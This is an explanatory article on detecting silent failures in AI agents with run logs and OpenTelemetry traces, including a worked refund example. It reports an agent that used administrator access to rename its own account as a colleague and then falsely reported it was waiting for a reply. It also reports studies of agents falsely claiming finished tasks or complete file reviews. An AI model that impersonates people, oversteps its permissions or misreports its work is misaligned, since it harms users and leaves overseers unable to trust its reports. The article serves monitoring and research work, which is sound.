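# Run Logs and Tool-Call Tracing for Finding Silent Failures in AI Agents

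## What silent failures are and why agents produce them

An AI *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools over several steps. A *tool call* is the model's request to run a function, such as a search, a file edit or a payment. The *harness* is the code around the model that builds its input, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log. A *run* is one execution of an agent, from the task it receives to its final output, and a *run log* is the structured record of everything captured about that run.

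Agents often depart from what the user asked without anything signaling an error. A run like this is called a *silent failure*. For example, a search may return nothing, but the model continues as if it had found something and reports success at the end. Engineers look for silent failures in run logs because the final output alone seldom reveals them.

### The renamed account

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, logged in to the chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply.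 The run ended after 22 minutes with the repository not copied and the agent's account still named "Alex Turner".

No step raised an error. The rename went through because an administrator may rename accounts, and the message went through too. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the rename and the message changed anything outside the agent, and they caused all the damage. Two of the results the agent received contained evidence of the mistake, but it acted on neither.

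The run comes from the released logs of *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of 175 office tasks. The benchmark's paper mentions a shortcut of this kind and attributes it to agents skipping the hard part of a task when they cannot find the next step. In the paper's account, though, the agent renames "another user". If both passages describe the same run, someone has to check the log to see whose name changed.

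### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a *fault* as the cause of an error, an *error* as a deviation in the system's state, and a *failure* as a departure from what the system was supposed to deliver. Wang and colleagues adapt this vocabulary to agents. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which a fault becomes an error when something activates it, the error propagates until it becomes a failure, and that failure can cause a new fault elsewhere.

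In the renamed-account run, the fault was the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. The error was the false entry in its working context that Alex Turner had received the question. The failure was the missing repository. An error does not always lead to failure. For example, an agent recovers if it corrects a malformed request after the request is returned.

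Programmers also use "error" to mean an exception or a status code. A silent failure contains at least one error in the dependability sense but no error message that anyone acts on.

Whether a run has failed depends on its task, which Wang and colleagues define as S = (G, I, A, B). G is a test of the end result, I is the set of conditions that must hold throughout, A is the set of actions the agent may take, and B is its budget. A run completes its task if G holds in the final state. To comply with policy, it must also use only actions in A and satisfy the conditions in I. The renamed-account run fails both tests because G required a running server and A did not include changes to the user directory.

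A run can also fail on the second count alone, and a grader that checks only the end state will pass it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes on a customer-service benchmark contained procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses them

Operators of online services watch uptime (whether the service answers), latency (how fast it answers) and error rate (the share of requests that return an error code). These measures would not have flagged the renamed-account run. An agent that reports every few seconds that it is still waiting looks healthy on all three.

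The measures suit conventional services because errors there are typically explicit and predictable, as Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) draw the same contrast in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. A traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can make a bad decision early and show the consequences only many steps later.

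Systems engineers met a version of this problem well before agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to define a gray failure as one in which at least one application that uses a system observes it to be unhealthy, while the system's own monitor observes it to be healthy. For example, the part of a server that handles requests may be stuck while another part keeps sending a regular "heartbeat" signal. A monitor that relies on the heartbeat counts the server as healthy, even though clients get no service.

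In one type of Azure incident, virtual machines had severe network problems, but their heartbeats still reached the monitor by a local route through the host machine, so recovery didn't begin until a customer complained. Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several signs of health instead of one, and measuring something closer to what users experience.

A successful status code is like a heartbeat signal from a cloud component. It shows that the tool answered, but not whether the answer was correct or whether the call was the right one for the task. Gray failures in the cloud often worsen until the component stops and the monitor detects the problem. An agent's run, however, may finish and deliver its output to the user without the monitor ever detecting a problem.

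### Why agents carry on

A developer writes the path from one step to the next in a conventional program, but an agent's model selects each action based on its context, so the same request can lead to different sequences of calls, several of them acceptable. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that two undisturbed runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A monitor therefore cannot treat every unfamiliar sequence as a fault.

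Kraishan's main experiment tested how agents respond when a tool call goes wrong. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks in a total of 1,920 trials, and in most trials the test software introduced a fault into one tool call. In some of these, the agent received an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter). In others, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

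Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the software had injected no fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value. Adding a prompt instruction to check each result made no difference. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel and not to the content a tool returns.

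The models were fairly small or old by late-2026 standards (Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families), so the difference between the two conditions matters more than the results within each. Not every overlooked value did harm. After a plausible wrong value, the rate at which agents reached their usual end state stayed within the normal variation between runs.

Models also write fluent text over missing data. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant agent system in daily use and documented 22 silent incidents in eight weeks. One began with a malformed character in a scraped web page. The character cut a request short, and the model's server rejected it with an HTTP 400 error. A logging function wrote the error text to the channel that carried data, and the text ended up in a cache where the next step expected research notes. The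 model at that step had instructions to find themes across the notes. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered to the user as a routine digest. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

Wu coins the term *fail-plausible* for this behaviour and presents it as an escalation of gray failure, in which the monitor lacks a signal. In fail-plausible behaviour, the user also receives a false signal.

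The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks, and they kept passing through most of the incidents. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. That figure gives some idea of how often people find the failures that tests miss, but it doesn't measure how well tests work in general, because it comes from a single system and the collection deliberately excluded failures the tests caught.

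### Five kinds

Pathak and colleagues list five kinds of silent failure in multi-agent systems. These also apply to single agents, where "lost context" means context lost on the way to a tool.

- *Drift*: the agent leaves the intended path and picks tools or further agents that are irrelevant to the request. Opening the user administration page in order to reach a colleague is drift.
- *Cycles*: the agent keeps replanning and calls the same tools or agents again. In runs that Wang and colleagues read, a coordinating agent flagged a loop and changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the loop came back in another form.
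- *Missing details*: the answer arrives without an error but lacks something the user asked for. A stock-market assistant that gives the price of a share, when the user wanted the price and the analysts' recommendation, has failed in this way.
- *Tool failures*: a tool returns something unexpected, or hits a rate limit, and the agent does not handle it. Wang and colleagues found agents passing placeholder text, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", to a tool that then reported success.
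- *Lost context*: the right information does not reach the agent or tool that depends on it. In several runs a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task description, and the team worked on the wrong question.

One run often belongs under several of these headings, since lost context can start a drift and a drift can turn into a cycle. Lost context is hard to catch as it happens. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 executions. Of the resulting failures, 21% gave no immediate signal.

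Empty results are especially suspect. In the longest incident Wu documents, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking access to the disk, and it blocked the diagnostic tools as well. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as "normal".

The five kinds describe how a run goes wrong. Wu instead sorted incidents by why nobody noticed, after finding that the same mechanism, such as a layer of code that catches errors without reporting them, kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

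### False reports of success

Any of the five can end with the agent saying the work is done. Advani defines *false success* as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of the system. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

Advani examined 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and classified 36% of them as false successes based on the wording of the closing message. The rate was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. Such a check may reduce false claims, but the telecom tasks also differ in other ways that could explain the lower rate.

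Newer models also misreport incomplete work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, sets of files to review. Every set fitted within the model's context window, and nobody had tampered with the tools. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it reached the agent. Agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

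The researchers had planted defects, and agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's report with the recorded tool calls, without assuming anything about intent. They point to training as a possible cause, though their experiment does not test this. Recent work suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what graders appear to reward, and a model can earn that reward by appearing to succeed.

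### Questions for a run log

Anyone reading a run log needs to know whether the run failed, and the agent's closing message is poor evidence of that. In its guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Soni notes in *ToolFailBench* that three failures can look similar when only the final answer is judged: skipping a necessary tool, calling it but ignoring the result, and inventing information after the call. They need different repairs, and telling them apart requires looking at the agent's intermediate steps.

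An agent's own summary of a run is often unreliable, and the harness that usually writes the log may be unreliable too. In some of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent partway through, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

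## How a tool call is recorded as a span

The harness, or a monitoring library attached to it, usually records each tool call as a *span*, a record of one timed operation with an identifier, a parent, a status and descriptive fields. The spans of one run form a tree called a *trace*. Engineers designed this format to find slow and broken parts in large web services, long before language models called tools. It works less well for silent failures, where the operation finishes normally and only its content is wrong.

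### Origins in web search

A single Google search query could pass through hundreds of servers, so an engineer who saw only that the query was slow couldn't tell which server had caused the delay. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman et al., 2010) describes Google's solution. Dapper gave a request an identifier, and each server that worked on the request recorded its part as a span under that identifier. Each span also included a reference to the span that had called it, so a program could later assemble the spans into a tree.

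Google built Dapper's tracing code into the few libraries that nearly all its programs used for threads and for calls between servers, so that each team wouldn't have to write its own. Programs that communicated in other ways, such as over raw network sockets, didn't show up in the traces. Dapper recorded the names of calls but not the data they carried, because the data could be private. Developers who wanted some of that data in the trace had to add it deliberately. Both choices remain in agent tracing, and both matter for silent failures.

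Many agent products now produce spans in the OpenTelemetry format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its *Inside the LLM Call* shows this for the coding assistant VS Code Copilot. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform in October 2026.

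### The parts of a span

An OpenTelemetry span has these main parts:

- *Trace ID*: a 16-byte number that all spans of the trace share. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* follows a web standard here, so that one process can pass the number on to another.
- *Span ID*: an 8-byte number for this span alone.
- *Parent span ID*: the ID of the span that encloses this one. The span at the top of the tree, the *root*, has none.
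- *Name and kind*: the name describes the operation. The kind is usually CLIENT for a request to another process and INTERNAL for work inside the same one.
- *Start and end time*: their difference is the duration.
- *Status*: Unset, Error or Ok.
- *Attributes*: named fields such as the model or the tool.
- *Events*: time-stamped notes about something that happened during the span, such as an exception.

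The parent ID records which operation contained which, but not which result influenced which decision. When an agent searches, reads the result and then sends a payment, the search and the payment are usually siblings under the same parent, so the tree doesn't show whether the search result influenced the payment. A reader has to work that out from the order and content of the spans.

### The conventions for agents

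Two programs can produce valid spans but give the same field different names, so OpenTelemetry publishes *semantic conventions*, which are agreed names and meanings for fields. Three of the operations in its generative AI conventions make up most of an agent's trace. The `invoke_agent` span covers the agent's work as a whole and contains a `chat` span for each request to a model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

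OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for model and tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines those for agents. Every field has a requirement level. The main ones are:

| Operation | Always required | Expected where available | Opt-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `invoke_agent` | operation name, provider | agent name, ID and version; conversation ID; model; token counts | messages |
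| `chat` | operation name, provider | model requested and model that answered; reason the model stopped; token counts | system instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | operation name | tool name, call ID, tool type and description | arguments, result |

All three must also carry the field `error.type` if the operation ended in an error.

The tool span has the fewest requirements. The only field it must always include is the operation name, which identifies it as a tool call without specifying the tool. The attribute for the tool's name is only recommended, although the name should also appear in the span's title. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists a stricter rule for that title among the changes in version 1.41 of the conventions.

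The model's request for a tool includes a call ID. If the tool span records the same ID, a reader can match the request with what the harness ran.

The table for tool spans has no field for whether a result was empty, how large it was or whether it answered the question. With content capture off, a search that finds ten records produces the same span as one that finds none, apart from the IDs and times.

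### How a span marks an error

When an operation such as a tool call fails, the *instrumentation* (the code that creates the span) should set the status to Error and fill in `error.type` with a short label, such as `timeout` or `500`. If the operation ends without an error, OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* requires the instrumentation to leave the status at Unset, so people who say a trace is "all OK" generally mean that none of its spans has the status Error.

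OpenTelemetry's Rust documentation reserves the status value Ok for application developers and operators who want to mark a span as successful. Ok overrides Error on the same span, regardless of which was set first. A developer who sets Ok at the end of every tool function can therefore erase an error that a library correctly recorded.

OpenTelemetry's *Exceptions* says that instrumentation should record an exception on a span only if no code has handled it by the time the span ends. OpenTelemetry's guidance also says not to record errors on the span if the program retried or handled them and the operation then completed gracefully. This is sensible for a web service, where a user whose page loads on the second attempt still gets the page. But a function that catches a timeout and returns an empty list has also handled its error in this sense, and the agent that receives the list cannot tell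 that a timeout occurred.

In practice, instrumentation also doesn't always follow the rules. OpenTelemetry's *Dude, where's my error?* explains that a program can attach an exception to a span without changing the span's status, because setting the status takes a separate call. A search for spans with status Error will miss these spans.

OpenTelemetry is also changing where exceptions are recorded. In March 2026 it deprecated the functions that write events, including exceptions, onto spans. New code should instead write each event as a log record linked to the current span, so an operator who collects traces but not logs could lose exceptions. OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API* advises operators to check after an upgrade that exceptions still appear in the views they use.

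### Why prompts, arguments and results are opt-in

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should not capture instructions, user messages or model output by default. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in, with a warning that they may be sensitive. OpenTelemetry cites storage cost, regulation and access as reasons. Engineers who need to see how fast a service runs often should not be able to read what its users wrote.

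Cost is a bigger problem for agents than for ordinary services because each `chat` span stores the chat history that the model received, so every new call records the earlier steps again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the input to call number *k* is about 1,000*k* tokens long, and a run of *n* calls records about 500*n*² tokens of input. For 100 calls, that is roughly five million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A long history can also exceed the limit that many monitoring systems set on the size of a single field.

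The OpenTelemetry conventions give developers three options for handling content. The default is to record none. Developers can also record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to testing environments and other places where volume and privacy rules allow it. For production systems with sensitive data or large amounts of data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting a reference on the span. The conventions don't yet explain how to write that reference and have a "TODO" where the explanation should be.

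Products generally keep the default of leaving content out. Copilot's traces contain model names, token counts and durations, but no content unless the user turns it on. Apache Airflow's *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)* describes a similar default for agents that run inside Airflow, a scheduler for data-processing jobs. Those traces include token counts, model, latency, tool names and the reason the model stopped, but not the text of prompts or completions.

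With full capture on, a tool's result appears on both the `execute_tool` span and in the input of the next `chat` span. The duplication takes up storage, but comparing the two copies can show whether the harness changed the result before passing it to the model, for instance by cutting it short.

### OpenInference and other names

Arize AI, a company that sells monitoring for AI systems, maintains another set of conventions called OpenInference. It adds fields to ordinary OpenTelemetry spans, so the same software can collect them. Each span has a kind, such as AGENT, LLM, TOOL or RETRIEVER, and stores its input and output in the general fields `input.value` and `output.value`. OpenInference's instrumentation records content unless the developer hides it, whereas OpenTelemetry's omits content by default. The recorded content helps developers investigate wrong results, but it can include personal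 data that needs protection.

The two sets also use different names for the model field. It is `gen_ai.request.model` in OpenTelemetry and `llm.model_name` in OpenInference. Anhaia's *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* describes a dashboard that filters on the first name and loses 40% of its spans because one library writes the second. The dashboard shows fewer calls but no error.

Providers can use the same name for different measurements. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's excludes them. OpenTelemetry's convention is to include them, so instrumentation for Anthropic's models has to add them to the count. Holloran is concerned with cost, but omitting this step could also mislead someone looking for lost context, since a sudden fall in input tokens might mean that the agent's history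 has gone missing or only that the cache was working.

### Whether the conventions are stable

OpenTelemetry labels its generative AI conventions "Development", so names and structures may still change. In June 2026, it moved the conventions to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers there. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported that month that the project had released a stable version, but this appears to be wrong.

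Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the GenAI conventions were still marked Development after the move to a new repository and had no official release by August 21. Datadog's monthly digest, *OpenTelemetry News*, lists the move under June and doesn't mention stabilization in any issue through October. On December 4, Holloran found everything in the new repository still marked Development. Shah's article also mentions a `gen_ai.tool.status` field, which would be useful for finding silent failures, but OpenTelemetry's table for tool spans doesn't include it.

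Instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old fields unless an operator opts in to the new ones, so two agents in the same company may describe the same action differently. Holloran advises teams to pin their instrumentation version and avoid building dashboards they can't rename. The field `error.type`, which marks a loud failure, is already stable, but the fields that would hold evidence of a silent failure can still change.

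### The refund run

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI support agent to refund order 1182, which cost 240 euros. An employee refunded it the day before. The agent has two tools: `lookup_refunds`, which lists earlier refunds for an order, and `issue_refund`, which pays a refund. Its instructions are to check for an earlier refund before paying.

The lookup tool is a short wrapper around a request to the payment system:

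```python
def lookup_refunds(order_id):
    try:
        return payments.list_refunds(order_id, timeout=5)
    except TimeoutError:
        return []
```

The last two lines are probably there to keep a slow payment system from crashing the agent. In this run, the payment system doesn't respond within five seconds, so the wrapper returns an empty list. The model infers that no refund exists and requests `issue_refund`. The payment system, which doesn't compare refunds with the original price, pays another 240 euros. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

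The trace has six spans, all with the trace ID `9e41c07ab25d4f6c8830d1f7725ae6b4`. The table shortens each span ID to its first four digits and gives times in seconds from the start of the run.

| Span ID | Parent | Name | Start | End | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `3f9a` | none | `invoke_agent refund_assistant` | 0.00 | 9.82 | Unset |
| `81c2` | `3f9a` | `chat example-model` | 0.02 | 1.31 | Unset |
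| `b47e` | `3f9a` | `execute_tool lookup_refunds` | 1.33 | 6.34 | Unset |
| `0d65` | `3f9a` | `chat example-model` | 6.36 | 7.92 | Unset |
| `e913` | `3f9a` | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 7.94 | 8.55 | Unset |
| `52ab` | `3f9a` | `chat example-model` | 8.57 | 9.82 | Unset |

Every span has the status that OpenTelemetry prescribes for success. The harness opened span `b47e` just before it called `lookup_refunds` and closed it when the function returned. The function caught the exception internally, so the instrumentation had no error to record. The agent also looked for an earlier refund before paying, as it should, so a check that only verifies the order of those steps would pass this run.

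The only oddity is the lookup's duration of 5.01 seconds. Someone who knows the timeout is five seconds might be suspicious, but a lookup that succeeded after 4.9 seconds would look much the same.

Turning on content capture adds the arguments and results of the two tools:

| Span ID | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `b47e` | order 1182 | `[]` |
| `e913` | order 1182, 240 euros | accepted |

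The empty list is now visible, but it could mean either that nobody had refunded the order or that the lookup failed. The payment system's records show two refunds of 240 euros for order 1182, the first dated the day before the run. A working lookup would have returned that first refund, so the lookup failed. The trace contains the faulty result, but a reader can recognize the fault only by comparing that result with a source outside the trace.

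In dependable-systems terms, the fault is in the wrapper, the error is the agent's incorrect inference that no refund exists, and the failure is the second payment. The inference was reasonable given what the model received. A team that read only the agent's messages might rewrite the prompt or switch models without fixing the wrapper, and the next timeout could cause another double payment.

A small change to the wrapper, letting the exception through, would have made the failure visible. The instrumentation could then have marked span `b47e` as Error with the type `timeout`, and the harness could have reported the failed lookup to the model. The model would probably have noticed, since agents usually noticed explicit errors in Kraishan's experiment.

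Some libraries create a span for every web request. One of them would also have helped here, by adding a seventh span with status Error beneath `b47e`. The status of `b47e` would still be Unset, because an error in a child span does not change its parent's status. An operator who looks only at the root span, or only at tool spans, would therefore still see no error.

### What instrumentation misses

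Instrumentation typically wraps a function. It can record the function's inputs, output and duration, but not what the function does internally, unless the code inside is also instrumented.

Swallowed exceptions, like the one in the refund run, are the simplest case. No general-purpose library can fix them from outside, because an empty list is often a correct answer. The developer has to fix them where the code catches the exception, either by marking the span as an error or by returning a result that distinguishes "no refunds" from "could not check".

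Retries can disappear from a trace in the same way. Holloran points out that, under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the span for a model call should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries. If the provider rejects the first attempt because of a rate limit and accepts the second, the trace shows one slow, successful call. The call's duration accurately reflects the delay the user experienced.

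A retry is more dangerous inside a tool that changes something. Suppose the payment system carries out a refund but its reply gets lost, and the code inside `issue_refund` sends the request again. Unless the request carries a key that lets the payment system recognize the repeat, the customer gets two refunds, and the trace shows a single `issue_refund` span with no error. Retries at a higher level are easier to see. When Airflow automatically reruns a whole task, each attempt appears in the same trace as a separate span with a try number.

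Calls outside the instrumented library leave no span of their own. OpenTelemetry's conventions note that application code often runs tools directly, and encourage developers to add spans by hand where automatic instrumentation doesn't cover them. An agent that can run shell commands is harder to trace, because it may write a script that sends fifty web requests and deletes a folder, and the trace then has one tool span for running the script. Some model providers also run tools such as web search on their own servers, where the customer's harness can't time them.

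Instrumentation that once worked can also stop producing spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how engineers have to find places in each agent framework's code where instrumentation can attach, map the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. If an update moves the function that the instrumentation was attached to, the agent keeps running but the spans stop. Configuration can also prevent spans from being emitted, as in Airflow, where a worker process without core tracing enabled emits no generative AI spans.

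A gap like this is hard to notice because an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out. One clue is the reason the model stopped, which a `chat` span can record even when content capture is off. In the refund run, the first two model calls stopped to request a tool, and a tool span follows each. If no tool span follows such a call, either the harness never ran the tool or nobody recorded it.

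## Bringing the records of a run into one place

The refund run had one harness and one trace. Larger systems divide the work among several agents, tool servers and model providers, and each usually keeps its own record. An agent's log may then contain a request and a plausible reply, while the evidence that the reply was wrong is in a log on another machine.

### One log per agent

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system for engineers who run large computer installations. An engineer asks for a dashboard in plain words, and an orchestrator agent passes the request to specialized agents that fetch data, match data formats or draw charts. Five of the six agents record their model and tool calls with a library built on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log. To follow one request, someone has to join the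 logs of every agent it reached.

The system's chart agent shows why that matters. Its prompt told the model not to wrap its output in a code block, but the program reading the output required one. Current models followed the prompt, so the agent would have returned successful HTTP responses but produced no charts. The orchestrator's log of such a run would record a successful reply, and the chart agent's log would contain a usable chart description that never became a chart.

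An engineer can try to match separate logs by time and content, but this fails when two users ask similar questions at the same time. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing trace context between the agents would let the engineer join the logs directly.

### Passing the identifier along

*Trace context* is the small piece of data that tells the receiver of a call which trace the call belongs to. Suppose the shop moved its refund lookup to a separate server and called it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. The request could look like this:

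```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "lookup_refunds",
   "arguments": {"order_id": "1182"},
   "_meta": {"traceparent":
     "00-9e41c07ab25d4f6c8830d1f7725ae6b4-b47e5d20c9f1a836-01"}}}
```

The `traceparent` value contains a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the calling span and a flag that marks the trace as sampled. The server creates its own span with the same trace ID and the calling span as its parent. It then sends a new `traceparent` with its own span ID to whatever it calls next. If the payment system also took part in the trace, its spans would appear beneath the lookup, and a reader could see a request still running when the wrapper stopped waiting.

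Both sides of a call must use the same field names. In a proposal for a related protocol, Cole gives the example of one program writing `traceparent` while the other looks for `otel.traceparent`. The calls would still work, but the trace would split in two. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) standardized the names to prevent this. Older software may still need a workaround. For example, Strands Agents, an agent framework, has to patch version 1 of MCP's Python package to continue a trace on the server side, while version 2 does this natively.

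Some services an agent calls also don't receive trace context. According to Anthropic's documentation, when tracing is on, its coding agent Claude Code sends `traceparent` to Anthropic's API and to MCP servers reached over HTTP, but not to third-party model providers. Claude Code also passes the context to the shell commands it runs, so a script that produces spans can attach them to the agent's trace. But the script needs its own export settings, because Claude Code doesn't pass its settings on.

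A trace ID alone may not cover a whole piece of work. Claude Code, for example, starts a new trace for each user prompt, and a session identifier on the spans links the traces. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents for the Agent Timeline* recommends putting one conversation ID on every span that an agent's actions trigger, including database queries and background jobs. Developers can send such metadata in a field called `baggage`. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) warns that this field is passed further than people expect and should never contain prompts, user text or secrets.

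### From the agent to a searchable store

Once the spans share an identifier, they still have to reach one place. In a typical OpenTelemetry setup, this takes four steps:

1. The library inside each program puts finished spans in a queue. By default, it sends them every five seconds, or sooner if 512 are waiting.
2. A *collector*, a separate program, receives spans from all the agents and servers. It can remove private data before passing them on.
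3. A store saves the spans, in whatever order they arrive.
4. An index lets engineers search by trace ID, run ID, tool or time. The viewer fetches all spans with one trace ID and builds the tree from their parent IDs.

Spans can disappear at any of these steps. Telemetry libraries drop data rather than interfere with the application, according to Honeycomb, a monitoring company. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* sets a default queue limit of 2,048 spans, and the library discards new spans while the queue is full. The collector retries a failed delivery for five minutes by default and then drops the data, according to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*. Operators can make the collector write its queue to disk, which protects the spans if the collector crashes but not if the agent crashes before sending them.

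A crash can lose trace data because the library exports only finished spans. If the process crashes during a tool call, neither the span for that call nor the root span, which finishes last, is exported. Spans that finished in the last few seconds may also be lost because they are still in the queue. An agent that pays a refund and crashes two seconds later can therefore leave no record of the payment.

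Trace viewers can detect some of these gaps. Honeycomb, for example, shows a row labeled "(missing)" when a span's parent isn't in the store. But engineers often compute error rates from root spans alone, which leaves out any run without a root span. A crash that prevents the root span from being recorded can therefore make the error rate look lower than it is.

For tools that change something, developers can close much of this gap by writing a record before the call starts. OpenTelemetry's library has a hook that runs at the start of each span, which developers can use to save a "refund started" entry immediately. If that entry has no matching end record, someone needs to check the outcome of the call.

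Export can also fail silently. Anthropic notes that if the collector is unreachable, an agent built with its Agent SDK runs normally, drops the telemetry, and reports the error only if the developer has turned on a diagnostic setting.

### Clocks that disagree

Readers of a trace often need to know whether an agent checked something before or after acting on it. Spans from one process share a clock, so their order is reliable. Clocks on different machines drift apart, and an error of about a millisecond remains even after synchronization, according to *Clock skew adjustment*, from a Packt textbook on tracing.

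Clock error can be much larger. Paice (2026), in *Opentelemetry*, shows a transaction that took 56.5 milliseconds but appeared to take over 26 seconds because one mainframe's clock was wrong. Paice corrected this with a setting in Jaeger, an open-source trace viewer, that shifts a span's times when they don't fit within its parent's.

In *The trace timeline whose timestamps were stamped by the client clock*, Pan (2026) objects that this correction assumes parent and child spans of similar length, which is rarely true when a model generates text. It also hides clock errors from the reader. A team that needs a reliable order can store the original times and have the harness number the steps. Each request leaves from the harness and each result returns to it, so its numbering doesn't depend on any other system's clock.

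### Links for parallel sub-agents

Neither a harness's step numbers nor the span tree shows which results fed into which step. If an orchestrator sends a question to three sub-agents and merges their answers, the merging step depends on all three, but a span can have only one parent.

In OpenTelemetry, a *link* connects a span to another span that isn't its parent. *Creating links between traces* suggests using links when a request is split into parallel operations, and New Relic suggests them for a step that combines several outputs. If the merged answer is wrong, a reader can follow the links back to each sub-agent's contribution. A span holds at most 128 links by default, so an orchestrator that merges 200 results, with one link for each, would lose 72 of the links.

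Developers can either nest a sub-agent's spans in the parent's trace, as Claude Code does, or treat the sub-agent's work as a separate run with its own linked trace. AAIF prefers separate traces because they keep the orchestrator's trace short enough to serve as an index. But a team that stores only some traces may then keep the orchestrator's and discard the sub-agents'.

### What sampling throws away

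Storing every span costs money, so many teams keep only a sample of traces. In *head sampling*, the system decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it, usually by a calculation on the trace ID. In *tail sampling*, the system waits until most or all of the spans have arrived and decides based on what they contain.

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* states that in high-volume systems, 1% of the data or less can often represent the rest very accurately. A sample that small works for measuring common properties, such as typical response time, but much less well for finding rare failures.

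Suppose one run in 2,000 fails silently and a team keeps a random 5% of runs. Among 100,000 runs, 50 fail silently, and the sample contains 2.5 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, and the chance of at most one is about 28%. If the 50 failures divide equally among five kinds, the team has a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of keeping no example of a given kind. The failures are also no easier to find in the sample, because they still make up only about one run in 2,000.

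Sampling is more likely to leave a run's records incomplete when sub-agents have separate traces. If the system samples each trace independently at 5%, the chance of keeping an orchestrator's trace and those of its three sub-agents is 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or one in 160,000. Basing the sampling decision on a shared run ID means all four traces are kept or dropped together.

Teams often also keep every trace that contains an error. This doesn't help with silent failures, because none of their spans has the status Error. It also makes silent failures look rarer relative to explicit errors than they are. If 1% of the 100,000 runs contain an explicit error, the team keeps all 1,000 of those but still only 2.5 silent failures. The ratio of runs with explicit errors to silent failures is then 400 to 1 in the stored traces, compared with 20 to 1 across all runs.

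### Keeping more runs in less space

Some teams may not need to sample their traces. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling for systems that produce tens of small traces per second or fewer, and 100,000 runs a day is just over one per second. Agent traces are not small, but much of their size is repeated chat history.

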